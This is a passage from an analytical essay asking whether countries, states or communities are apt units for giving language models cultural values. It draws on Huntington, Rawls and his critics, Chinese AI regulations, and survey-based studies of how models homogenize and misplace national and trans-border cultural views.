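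Neither quotation is good evidence about a civilization, because a single company wrote the first and a single government wrote the second. Confucius did not teach socialism, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have Confucian traditions without the Chinese regulation. Gardels undermines the idea of a single West by quoting Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral. Mensch complains that American models spread American values, which differ from French values "in subtle but important ways". In his view, a model made for the West in general would not suit France.

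### One person, several affiliations

A bloc also gives each person a single label, which leaves out their other identities and how strongly they feel each one. Huntington writes that a resident of Rome may define himself as a Roman, an Italian, a Catholic, a Christian, a European and a Westerner, and may feel some of these more strongly than others. He defines the man's civilization as the broadest group with which he identifies intensely. Nobody can know which group that is without asking him, but researchers who sort survey respondents into zones go by their country. A Roman who feels strongly Catholic and hardly European might think he has more in common with Catholics in Manila than with secular Swedes, but classifying him as "Western" treats his Catholicism as less important without asking him.

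Which affiliation matters can also depend on where a person is. Huntington cites the political scientist Donald Horowitz's example of an Ibo from eastern Nigeria. He may be known as an Owerri Ibo or an Onitsha Ibo in his home region, but he is simply an Ibo in Lagos, a Nigerian in London, and an African in New York. Huntington uses the example to show that contact with strangers makes people more conscious of their broader identities, but it also shows that other people do much of the labelling. If this man asks a model how to divide an inheritance, the customs of his home town may matter more to him than being called an African in New York.

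Huntington's article offers a partial reply, arguing that cultural identities are harder to change or combine than political ones. Communists can become democrats, and a person can be half-French and half-Arab, but being half-Catholic and half-Muslim is more difficult. People can switch sides in a conflict over ideology, but in a conflict between civilizations their side depends on what they are, which Huntington calls "a given that cannot be changed". In places such as Bosnia and Sudan, having the wrong identity could get a person killed.

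This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement in the same article that people can and do redefine their identities, and that civilizations change as a result. But it does explain why one affiliation can come to matter more than all the others in a war. A gunman at a checkpoint who asks about a man's religion will not care that he is also a Roman, a father and a trade unionist. A developer faces no such pressure to reduce a user to one label, and a user who wants advice may need the model to consider several.

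## What do language models do when asked to represent a country's values?

When a developer tells a model to answer as a Jordanian, the result depends on how the model portrays Jordan as well as on what Jordanians think. Researchers have found that models often understate disagreement within countries, understate differences between countries, and describe peoples who live on both sides of a border as though they belonged to one state. A fault that more accurate models would correct is a reason to improve the models, but one that comes from using countries as units is a reason to use other units.

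### Too much agreement within a country

Homogenization means portraying a group's members as more alike than they are. To detect it, researchers need to know how much the members actually agree. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists introduced in 1986 for questions where the investigator doesn't know which answers the group considers correct. For example, an anthropologist might ask villagers which plants cure a fever. If the villagers share a body of knowledge, their answers should resemble one another, and the anthropologist can use that resemblance to infer the shared answers.

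The calculation has four steps:

1. Correlate each person's answers with every other person's, which gives a table of agreement.
2. Find the single pattern that accounts for as much of this table as possible.
3. Give each person a "competence" score for how closely they follow the pattern.
4. Average everyone's answers, giving more weight to people with higher scores. The result is the consensus answer to each question.

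The strength of the consensus is the share of the table that the single pattern accounts for. If every pair among N people has the same positive correlation r, then

strength of consensus = (1 + (N − 1) · r) ÷ N

For three people, a correlation of 0.5 gives 67% and one of 0.8 gives 87%. "Competence" here means only closeness to the prevailing answers, so a Greek atheist may understand Greek religion perfectly and still get a low score.

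Pothugunta and Lalor applied this method to World Values Survey answers from ten countries in 12 domains, such as religious values and perceptions of corruption. For comparison, they asked ten models how someone from each country would answer. They worded the prompt six ways, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. The models included GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3 and several of Qwen. The newest, GPT-OSS 120B, dates from August 2025, so the results don't describe current systems.

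They also divided the countries by the chance that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups. This chance is higher in the "mixed" countries (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States) than in the "homogeneous" ones (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands). The table shows eight of the 12 domains. A match means the models' consensus answer, rounded to the nearest option, was the same as the people's. Extra agreement is the strength of the models' consensus minus the strength of the people's.

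| Domain | Match, mixed countries | Match, homogeneous countries | Extra agreement, mixed countries | Extra agreement, homogeneous countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | +0.17 | +0.18 |
| Corruption | 80% | 88% | +0.23 | +0.12 |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Economic values | 28% | 32% | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Security | 77% | 37% | +0.08 | −0.07 |
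| Social trust and membership | 40% | 54% | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Ethical values | 34% | 50% | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.31 |

On religion, the models' answers mostly matched the consensus among people but overstated its strength. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another, but their answers often differed from people's. On ethical values and happiness, people agreed with one another more than the models did. In the homogeneous countries, this was also true of security and, very slightly, of social trust. Some of the happiness questions are about whether the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine or shelter in the past year, which a model can hardly infer from nationality.

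The share of matches did not differ significantly between the two groups in any domain, although a single national answer might be expected to fit mixed countries worse. But each group had only five countries, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

Each prompt also asked for one answer from "someone" in the country, so the 60 sets of answers don't represent 60 simulated citizens. Even a model with perfect information about how Greeks disagree had to choose one answer, and other models could reasonably choose the same one. Similarly, ten meteorologists would give similar figures for a typical July temperature in Athens, even though July days vary. The study therefore shows how uniform the answers are when users ask for a typical person, but not how much disagreement the models would report if asked about it.

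*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) avoided this problem by giving models particular people to imitate. Each prompt described one World Values Survey respondent in about 60 words, including age, gender, country, religion, trust in others and rough position on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The models then predicted that person's answers. The test covered 10,000 answers to six questions in 12 countries. For each country and question, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions varied as much as the real answers did.

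Ten of the eleven models tested without extra training on the survey had ratios below 1, from 0.58 for GPT-4o to 0.87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The exception was the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained to follow instructions and exaggerated the spread (1.22). The first stage of instruction training cut its ratio to 0.59 and raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Ziaei then trained a later version of this model on survey answers. Its accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, the best result in the study, but its ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50. The ratio was 0.11 for Nigeria, against 0.70 to 0.87 for the Western, rich and democratic countries.

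Even a good guesser's answers would vary less than people's real answers. If a description of a person accounts for a quarter of the variance in answers, the best single guesses will have half the standard deviation of the real answers, because √0.25 = 0.5. Scoring by accuracy also rewards uniformity. Choosing the most common answer to each question in each country would have been right 63.2% of the time, more often than any of the models, while giving everyone in a country the same answers.

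But drawing answers at random from a model's probabilities, instead of always giving the most likely answer, would recover the missing spread if those probabilities reflected how uncertain the model's guesses were. When Ziaei tried this, only 3.7% of the most accurate model's predictions changed and its ratio rose only from 0.50 to 0.51, because the model had become far too confident. Ziaei also trained a smaller model with a reward for matching the distribution of answers, but its ratio was only 0.21. Mixing in predictions from an unaligned model raised the most accurate model's ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 in a held-out test, but the ratio for Nigeria reached only 0.36.

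Giving a model more detail about a person doesn't necessarily help either. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 42 questions from the same round of the European Social Survey that Wightman and colleagues used. When Qwen's prompt described respondents only by gender, age and year of birth, its average answers for the 30 countries were almost unrelated to the real ones (a median correlation of −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. Adding further facts, such as education, income and politics, didn't consistently improve the results, and both models' predictions for individuals were almost useless whatever the prompt included. A model told about a retired Polish trade unionist therefore answers much as it would for any Pole. Larger models may use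 the extra facts better.

Greater accuracy in the usual sense would not fix homogenization, since the most accurate model in Ziaei's study was among the worst affected. A model that accurately reported the distribution of answers within each country would fix it. Homogenization also appears when prompts describe social groups instead of countries, so replacing countries with social groups isn't enough. But a developer who asks for the one answer that represents Jordan cannot learn from it how Jordanians disagree, however good the model is.

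### Too little difference between countries

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tests whether models can estimate how countries differ in judging ordinary behaviour. It uses a survey from 2023 and 2024 in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario placed one of 15 behaviours in one of ten situations, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating.

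The models greatly understated how much societies differ. For the average scenario, the standard deviation of their estimates across societies was 43% to 49% of the standard deviation in the survey, or 47% to 54% after correcting for the survey's sampling error. Within a society, however, their ratings varied more across scenarios than the respondents' did, so a general tendency toward moderate ratings doesn't explain the understatement.

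The models were also poor at identifying which societies accept a behaviour more than others. The correlation between estimated and surveyed ratings across societies averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, and it varied greatly by behaviour. For GPT-5, it was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, which would give models more to learn from.

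The two faults interact. Suppose a model gets the average across all societies right. Its squared error, relative to the error from giving every society that same average, is

relative error = 1 + k² − 2 · r · k

where k is the spread of the estimates as a share of the real spread, and r is their correlation with the real ratings. A result of 1 means that the model does no better than ignoring the society altogether. With GPT-5's averages of k = 0.49 and r = 0.27, the relative error is about 0.98. This is a rough figure, since both values vary by scenario, but it suggests that GPT-5's knowledge of differences between societies was almost worthless overall. If a developer stretched the estimates to their full real spread (k = 1) without improving the pattern, the relative error would rise to 1.46. Getting the pattern wrong is therefore the more serious fault, and fixing the size of the differences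 alone would make matters worse.

The survey respondents were volunteers, and in the average society 70% of them were students, so the models might have been describing the wider population correctly. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about university students in 54 societies and compared its estimates with the students' ratings. The correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. Prompting in local languages raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 in 16 societies, but the estimated differences between societies were still too small. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries' answers when prompted in either English or Arabic.

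When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings were closest to their own estimates for the United States in three of four cases, and second closest in the fourth. But the ratings weren't especially close to Americans' actual survey answers. Depending on the model, the answers of between three and 23 other societies were closer.

The newest models do better on broad values. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, by having them answer a questionnaire based on Hofstede's dimensions for 20 countries in 20 languages. The models' average scores for all the countries were near the middle of nearly every scale. Their answers matched India best, but only because Indians' real scores are close to the global average. To correct for this, the study divided each country's distance from the global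 average by the models' error for that country. On this measure, the United States came first with 1.99, Germany second with 1.13 and Bangladesh last with 0.59.

By contrast, Daryani and colleagues found that the four 2026 models they tested mostly kept countries as far apart on the Inglehart–Welzel map as the surveys do. The spread was significantly too small in three of the eight combinations of model and axis. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest shortfall, showing 65% of the spread found in the surveys between traditional and secular countries. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash showed no significant shortfall on either axis. The contrast between the two studies makes it plausible that models have improved, but doesn't prove it, because the studies used different questionnaires and methods.

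Better data and training could correct this fault, because the models are misjudging countries and the choice of countries as units isn't the cause. Researchers who used villages or professions instead would face the same problem, probably with less survey data to reveal it. Where data exist, a model may not be worth consulting. In Wang's study, a simple average of neighbouring countries' survey results came closer to a country's actual answers than either language model did.

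### Values that change over time

Matching a country's survey answers from one year doesn't show that a model can track how the country's values change. Daryani and colleagues compared their models with World Values Survey results for 40 countries, each surveyed three or four times between about 1999 and 2023. They first named only the country in the prompt and checked which past survey the model's answers most resembled. They then added the years and measured how far each country's position on the map shifted in the model's answers.

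| Model | Average lag behind the latest survey | Share of real change captured (median of ten countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | 68% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | 56% |

These lags are averages over the 36 countries whose values had shifted noticeably. The latest survey is often several years old. Germany's was in 2018, so an answer seven years behind it would describe the Germany of 2011. Telling a model the year of the latest survey barely changed how close its answer was.

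The last column covers ten countries that moved steadily in one direction, including Brazil, Germany and Turkey. All four models understated how far these countries moved. The models overstated movement in the four countries that had barely changed (Colombia, Cyprus, the Philippines and Russia), though four countries are too few to establish a pattern. Both results could arise if the models applied roughly the same drift toward secular and self-expression values to every country.

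To test for this, Daryani and colleagues shuffled each model's movements among the periods between surveys. If a model's answers reflect when a country changed, assigning the movements to the wrong periods should make them match the surveys less well. For GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus, shuffling made no significant difference in the full sample. Only Gemini 3.6 Flash passed every version of the test.

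If a model shifted every country's values in the same direction, it would be most misleading about countries whose values reversed direction. The surveys show six such countries: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Because sampling error can look like a reversal, the researchers also required the reversal to appear in a separately constructed index of values, which excluded Vietnam. This left 24 combinations of country and model. In only four did the model both change direction sharply at the right survey and cover at least half the actual distance. Claude Opus 4.8 almost exactly reversed Zimbabwe's direction at the right point, in 2012, but moved it only 19% of the actual distance.

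More accurate models could correct much of this, because the old surveys are available to learn from. But a model adjusted to match a country's latest survey will keep giving the same answers as people's values change. The same would happen with a religious community or a profession, so this is a reason to update the target rather than to abandon countries as the unit.

### Peoples who live across borders

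A trans-border community is a people whose members live in more than one state and keep ties across the border. *Knowing Is Not Telling* examined nine such communities on China's south-western border, including the Wa, the Jingpo (called Kachin in Myanmar) and the Hani (called Akha in Thailand). It tested whether models describe these peoples as belonging to a single country and, if so, whether they do so because they lack the facts.

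The test used pairs of questions. One asked for an open answer, for instance about a community's history or festivals, and the other asked for a yes or no about a related connection across the border. Each question was a separate query, so the yes-or-no question could not supply the connection for the open answer. If a model gets the yes-or-no question right but leaves the connection out of its open answer, missing knowledge can't explain the omission. In one case, a model confirmed that the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture, but denied any connection across the border when asked openly about that culture.

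The researchers put eleven pairs for each community to GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in English and Chinese, which gave 396 open-ended answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet, scored these from 4 to 12. An answer scored higher if it described ties across the border, accepted that people can belong to more than one nation, and took the community rather than a state as its subject. Nine people with both ties to the communities and training in ethnology scored a sample of 144 answers, and their scores agreed fairly well with the model's.

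Whether a model could confirm a fact made no measurable difference to how it described the community. Open answers averaged 8.50 when the model got the paired fact right and 8.35 when it got it wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three further models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6) gave a similar result, 8.45 against 8.79.

The researchers also counted answers with any of five kinds of single-nation framing, such as presenting a community only as a Chinese minority or mentioning its members abroad as an afterthought. They found such framing in 32.8% of all answers, with rates of 10.1% for GPT-5.1 in English and 62.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in Chinese. One of DeepSeek's Chinese answers described the Wa at length as a people of Yunnan province without mentioning Myanmar's Wa State. In 14 cases, DeepSeek replaced some or all of the answer with statements of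 Chinese policy on minorities, which GPT-5.1 never did. Of the three additional models, only Qwen, which is also Chinese, did the same.

The gap between 10.1% and 62.6% reflects differences between both models and languages. Chinese prompts produced more single-nation framing in all five models, but the names may partly explain this. All nine communities are among China's 56 official ethnic groups, and a Chinese question about the Dai uses the name of the official category. A model that answers by describing the Dai in China has arguably understood the question. The researchers acknowledge that Chinese has a ready-made national category, and suggest testing the Kurds, the Sami and the Rohingya, whose situations differ.

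Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, found a related effect of language on answers about who invented what. They asked eleven models about 21 disputed inventions in 12 languages and collected 75,896 answers. The models named Alexander Popov as an inventor of radio, alone or with others, in 85% of answers in Russian, 37 percentage points more often than in other languages. They named Bi Sheng, the Chinese pioneer of movable type, 19 points more often in Chinese. Famous English-speaking inventors such as Alexander Graham Bell appeared in nearly every answer about their inventions in every language. So the language of a question can make a model more likely to give one nation's version of history, even when the user has not mentioned a nation. This evidence concerns historical facts and may not apply to values. The model Durmus and colleagues tested, for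 example, did not give opinions closer to those of Russians when asked in Russian.

Giving models more knowledge or matching them more closely to each country's surveys would do little for trans-border communities. The models could already confirm most of the connections they left out, and a survey of 1,000 people would include about one respondent from a community that makes up one in 1,000 of the population. A model could therefore misrepresent the Wa, a trans-border community like the Kurds, without any national score getting worse. This part of the problem does follow from using countries as units.

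Naming a community instead of a country in the prompt does not fully solve the problem, however. The questions in *Knowing Is Not Telling* were about communities, yet the models still often answered in terms of one country. The researchers suspect this is partly because official and encyclopedic sources describe these peoples by national category, but they could not test this without access to the models' training data. If they are right, developers who want to represent the Wa would need sources that describe the Wa on both sides of the border, as well as prompts that name them.

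## Can a state speak for the values of its people?

DeepSeek's model answered questions about border peoples by stating Chinese government policy on minorities instead of describing the peoples themselves. Whether a developer should accept such answers depends on two claims that are easily confused. The first is that a state may impose legal requirements on AI systems used in its territory. The second is that a state truly represents its people's values, so a model that follows official positions also matches those values.

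A state's claim to legal authority needs different evidence from its claim to speak for its people's culture. Legal authority depends on how the government makes its laws and whether people have reason to obey them. The cultural claim depends on what people think, so surveys can provide evidence against it. Jordanian law sets the minimum age for marriage even if most Jordanians would prefer a different one, so a model should report that age without adding that Jordanians believe in it. A polling institute may know Jordanian opinion better than any minister does, but it has no right to command anyone.

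### What China requires of AI

China's government refers throughout its AI rules to "core socialist values", a list of twelve that the Communist Party announced in 2012. The list includes prosperity, democracy, harmony, freedom, equality, patriotism and friendship. Many Finns would accept most of it, so the words matter less than who decides what they require of a chatbot.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), which cover deepfakes and similar content, list promoting these values as one of their purposes. A draft rule of April 2023 went further, saying that the content of generative AI should embody them. Gardels quotes that wording, but the government later changed it. The final text, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023),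 requires providers and users of these services to "uphold" the values and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes ethnic hatred or spreads false information. The draft seemed to require every answer to display the values, while the final rule is closer to a general duty followed by a list of prohibitions.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, turned the prohibitions into a test. At least 90% of a sample of a model's answers must be free of 31 listed risks. Under the standard, providers should also refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, so a company can't comply by refusing everything political. Companies, including DeepSeek, drafted the standard with universities and state bodies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,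 has translated a separate draft standard on training data, whose list of risks begins with content that violates core socialist values.

The newest rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover AI companions, which imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service, work assistants or educational tools. Companions may not produce content that violates core socialist values, and their training data must also conform to those values. The article on training data in the 2023 measures does not mention the values, but the state already controlled what other models learn from. Under the 2025 standard, all providers of generative AI services must filter "illegal and unhealthy information" out of their training data and reject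 any source if such information makes up more than 5% of its content. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the new measures add to the 2023 rules and do not replace them.

An earlier draft of the companion rules also required training data to reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture". Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that companies would struggle to turn this into concrete steps. The final text keeps the political requirement but drops the cultural one, perhaps for that reason.

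Neither the 2023 nor the 2026 set of measures requires companies to find out what Chinese people value. Users can complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the rules, but the authorities decide what the rules mean. A model could therefore comply fully and still misrepresent what most people in China think about marriage, work or religion. The measures are evidence of what the government requires, so a developer who wants to know what Chinese people think needs other evidence.

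A state can also use its authority without choosing values for its citizens. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) ("value embedding and procedural defence"), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University compares China's draft companion rules with laws in New York and California. Xin writes that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and let users decide what relationship to have with it, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and aims to build values into the design. The American laws bind companies as firmly as the Chinese rules do on the points they cover, but they don't prescribe what sort of companionship people should want.

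### Civilizational states and national models

Some governments claim to represent a whole civilization. *AI Nationalism and the Multipolar Future*, an opinion piece in E-International Relations, reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, often describe India as a civilizational state, rooted in ancient traditions and now undergoing renewal. It says their government wants AI to reflect India's civilizational values. Xi Jinping similarly describes China as a continuous civilization five thousand years old, with the Communist Party as its custodian.

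Most of the Indian examples in the piece are public projects, not rules about what a model may say. The government pays to digitize manuscripts and ancient sites, and the Bhashini and AI4Bharat programmes build tools for Indian languages. A Tamil speaker can use a Tamil speech tool without accepting any view of what India is, so these projects do not depend on the civilizational claim. That claim is harder to defend. The piece describes India's approach as relatively pluralist but also designed to align AI with a Hindu civilizational identity, and about 14% of Indians were Muslim at the 2011 census. Huntington let the borders of his civilizations run through states, whereas a civilizational state assigns everyone inside its borders to a single civilization.

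Heritage projects also can't show what people value today. Chinese universities and companies have trained models such as GujiBERT and SikuGPT on classical texts, and a database begun in 2025 is meant to turn oracle bones and old inscriptions into a "Chinese civilization corpus". A model trained on this material may read classical Chinese very well, but the texts record what a small literate minority wrote centuries ago, not what people in China now think about, for example, parents' claims on their children's income.

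Gardels reports that Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, defended national differences when asked whether censorship would distort Chinese models. Lee replied that each cultural zone will censor different things: criticism of the Party in China, some speech about race and gender in the West, and blasphemy against Muhammad in the Islamic world. These cases are less alike than Lee suggests. Most people in a devout country might well support a ban on blasphemy, and a survey could test whether they do. But a ban on criticizing the ruling party shields the government from criticism by the people it claims to speak for, and makes their support harder to measure.

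National AI programmes do not always produce models that reflect local values. Luther and Brown report limited results from attempts in Sweden and Japan to train models for the national culture from the start. Developers can still have good reasons to build a national model, such as better handling of Swedish or less dependence on foreign suppliers.

### A Chinese model with an American profile

Luther and Brown's study of December 2025 provides the clearest test of whether a model takes on the values of its developer's country. They asked eight models 24 questions, mostly about the ideal job and private life, 50 times for each prompt. They combined the answers into scores on six Hofstede dimensions, and measured the distance from a country by adding up the gaps:

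distance = Σ |model's score − country's score|

The table shows each model's distance from China's profile.

| Model | No country named | Told to answer as an average person from China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 314 | 189 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 258 | 180 |
| GPT-5 | 237 | 181 |
| GPT-4.1 | 223 | 185 |
| Mistral Large | 218 | 171 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 161 | 135 |
| Llama 3.1 | 145 | 170 |
| GPT-4 | 121 | 175 |

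When the prompt named no country, the two Chinese models scored further from China than any of the others, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored closest to the United States. When the prompt named China, most of the gap between the Chinese models and the others closed. DeepSeek-V3 scored 80 for individualism with no country named and 7 when told to answer as a Chinese person. The developer was the same both times, so its nationality can't have determined the score.

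The exact order of the models is less reliable. Luther and Brown added a constant to each dimension to centre the range of scores across all their models and prompts on 50. A different set of models would have changed the constants and therefore the distances from China, possibly by enough to change the order. The study also includes models from only one Chinese company, and newer models have since replaced all eight that it tested. Luther and Brown conclude that models reflect their training data and not their country of origin, which is plausible, but they did not examine any training data.

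The result leaves open whether a developer's nationality makes a difference, because the questions were about bosses, promotion and free time rather than topics that Chinese law restricts. DeepSeek's statements of minority policy did concern one of those restricted topics. The law may well have shaped a few politically sensitive answers while leaving the model's other answers close to those of Americans. If so, DeepSeek is an example of a state having authority over a model that does not resemble its people.

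### The case for states

A state has practical advantages over the other units. Its officials can inspect a company, fine it or order it to stop a service. "Confucian culture" has no officials to do this, and the Kurds have no regulator with power over a company in California. China's rules on AI companions set fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation harms someone's life or health. A large company can easily afford that, but the authorities can also close the service. States can also be answerable to their people. Voters can't remove the company staff who write a model's principles, but in a democracy they can remove a government whose AI rules they dislike, and courts can strike those rules down.

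Another argument for letting the state set the rules is self-determination. If Jordan's government sets none, a foreign company's defaults still reach Jordanians, so they are not deciding for themselves. A people that has long had others decide for it may reasonably prefer its own legislature's rules, even when the legislature makes mistakes.

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known modern defence of this kind of respect in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He made peoples, rather than individuals, the parties to a just international order. A people in his sense has a government that serves its fundamental interests, citizens united by "common sympathies", and a willingness to deal with other peoples on fair terms. He avoided the word "state" because states had traditionally claimed the right to wage war for their own ends and the right to treat their populations as they pleased, and he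 denied peoples both rights.

To find fair terms, Rawls imagined representatives of peoples choosing principles without knowing their own people's size, wealth or power. He thought these principles would include independence, equality, non-intervention and respect for basic human rights. He also argued that liberal peoples should tolerate "decent" peoples who are not liberal. His invented example, Kazanistan, reserves high office for Muslims, but it respects basic rights, consults every group before it decides and does not attack its neighbours. Its officials have to listen to dissent and answer it. Rawls thought that outsiders who punished such a people for not being liberal would deny it respect and discourage it from reforming itself.

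Applied to AI, Rawls's argument gives a foreign company a reason to obey Kazanistan's laws even where it would prefer others. It gives much less support to a government's claim to speak for its people, because it is about how outsiders should treat a people and does not show that the government's statements about them are true. Rawls requires consultation because officials do not already know what everyone values, and he does not count a government as decent if it shuts people out of political decisions, even if it treats them kindly.

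### The cosmopolitan replies

Charles Beitz had criticized the comparison between states and persons twenty years earlier in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). People have a claim to run their own lives because they can form aims and pursue them. Beitz argued that a state does not inherit this claim, and that its right to be left alone depends on how just its institutions are. In a 2000 essay on Rawls's book, he objected that Rawls gives peoples a moral standing of their own, whereas a cosmopolitan would begin with the interests of individuals. On this view, "Jordan wants models to discourage divorce" is at best shorthand for what some Jordanians want, and Jordanians who want something else count equally.

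Thomas Pogge questioned whether "peoples" can be identified at all. In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (1994), a reply to an earlier version of Rawls's argument, he pointed out that in much of the world official borders do not follow shared language, ethnicity or history, and that being a people is a matter of degree. Rawls accepted that conquest and migration had mixed groups within most countries, but replied in effect that somebody has to take responsibility for a territory, and that a government can do so no matter how arbitrary its borders are.

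That is a good reply about authority, because someone has to decide whether companion apps may offer virtual partners to children in Nigeria, and the accidents of the 1914 merger do not make the Nigerian government a worse candidate than a company. But being responsible for a territory does not mean a government knows what the people there value, so Pogge's objection still applies to the claim that a state can speak for their culture. A cosmopolitan can also accept the authority of states as a means of serving individuals. In another essay, Pogge proposed dividing power among political units of several sizes, from the neighbourhood to the world, with none of them supreme.

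### Dissenters and citizens abroad

An unelected government has the weakest claim to speak for its people, because they never authorized it to do so. It may still share their views, and surveys may suggest that it does. But if the government punishes criticism, those surveys are less reliable, since some people will give the safe answer. AI rules can add to the problem. China's 2026 measures bar AI companions from producing "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own, and from stirring up confrontation between groups. A dissenter may find that a compliant model leaves out her view, but the omission is not evidence that few people share it.

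A fair election doesn't ensure that a government represents its people's values on each issue. In a hypothetical country, five equal groups of voters care about three issues, and each group votes for the party it agrees with on most of them.

| Voters | Religious holidays | Abortion | Parents' say in marriage | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Party A | Party A | Party B | Party A |
| Group 2 | Party A | Party B | Party A | Party A |
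| Group 3 | Party B | Party A | Party A | Party A |
| Group 4 | Party B | Party B | Party B | Party B |
| Group 5 | Party B | Party B | Party B | Party B |

A party can win an election even when most voters prefer its opponent's position on each issue, which political scientists call Ostrogorski's paradox. For example, Party A could win 60% of the vote while 60% of voters side with Party B on each of three issues. Party A would have the right to govern and pass laws, including laws about AI, but a developer who took its programme as the nation's values would be wrong about the majority's view on all three issues. Real elections rarely produce such an extreme result, but voters always choose between bundles of policies, so their votes are a poor record of what they think about any one policy.

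Minorities can lose even when the majority gets its way. In October 2026 China's government proposed export controls on some AI technology, and the proposal is still open for comment. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists minority languages among the subjects the government proposes to control mainly for state security. A state may have grounds for controlling such exports, but a government that treats its minorities' languages as a security matter is badly placed to speak for those minorities.

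Laws also apply within a territory, while people keep their values when they move. China's 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public on the mainland. They cover a German engineer who uses such a service in Shanghai, but not a Chinese student in Berlin or people in Hong Kong, most of whom are Chinese citizens. The 2025 standard distinguishes "domestic" from "foreign" training data, and CSET's translator notes that the Chinese word for "foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. In its AI rules, then, the Chinese state uses a smaller unit than the nation it claims to represent, and a much smaller one than Chinese civilization.

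That is reasonable as a matter of jurisdiction, because a law needs a territorial limit. But the student in Berlin has the same values she had in Shanghai a month before, so if she asks a model how she should mourn her grandmother, the change of jurisdiction is no reason for it to answer differently.

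## Would communities be better units than nations?

When the Chinese student moved to Berlin, she left China's jurisdiction but kept her family ties, and she may well mourn her grandmother as her family does. A unit based on such ties would still include her. In this debate, a community is a set of people joined by a shared practice, by regular dealings with one another, or by recognising one another as members. The nurses on a hospital ward are a community in this sense, and so are the Kurds, most of whom have never met. Sharing a recorded trait, such as being under 30, doesn't make people a community, because they may have none of these connections.

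A community is a good unit, by the test of Taras and colleagues, if its members differ little from one another and a great deal from outsiders. Whether a community passes probably depends on the topic, since Quakers are likely to agree more about war than about diet. The three main projects described below did not measure whether members of a community agree with one another more than with their compatriots. Akaliyski and colleagues found that knowing people's ethnic or religious group adds little once their nation is known, which is a reason not to assume that members of a community do. Community methods may still have other advantages, such as finding out what people want from an AI instead of inferring it from a survey about life in general.

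### Culture as something people do

*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) argues that much research on AI and culture runs into the same problems because it lacks a theory of culture. It reviews the limitations stated in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. Of these papers, 36% used nationality to distinguish cultures. Forty percent acknowledged that they covered only a few cultures, and 28% that their categories were too coarse to capture differences within a group.

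Zhou and colleagues take their theory from sociocultural linguistics, which studies how people use language to place themselves and others socially. Early sociolinguists sorted speakers into broad categories such as class and gender. Later ones studied local networks, and then came to treat identity as something people perform through speech, clothes and even make-up. The linguists Mary Bucholtz and Kira Hall summarised the approach in five principles:

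- Emergence: identity arises in interaction, so one person can take on several cultural roles.
- Positionality: identity has many levels, from nationality down to a stance someone takes in a single conversation.
- Indexicality: ways of speaking or acting come to point to social meanings, as calling a fizzy drink "pop" points to the American Midwest.
- Relationality: identities get their meaning from their relation to other identities.
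- Partialness: every account of an identity is incomplete and depends partly on who gives it.

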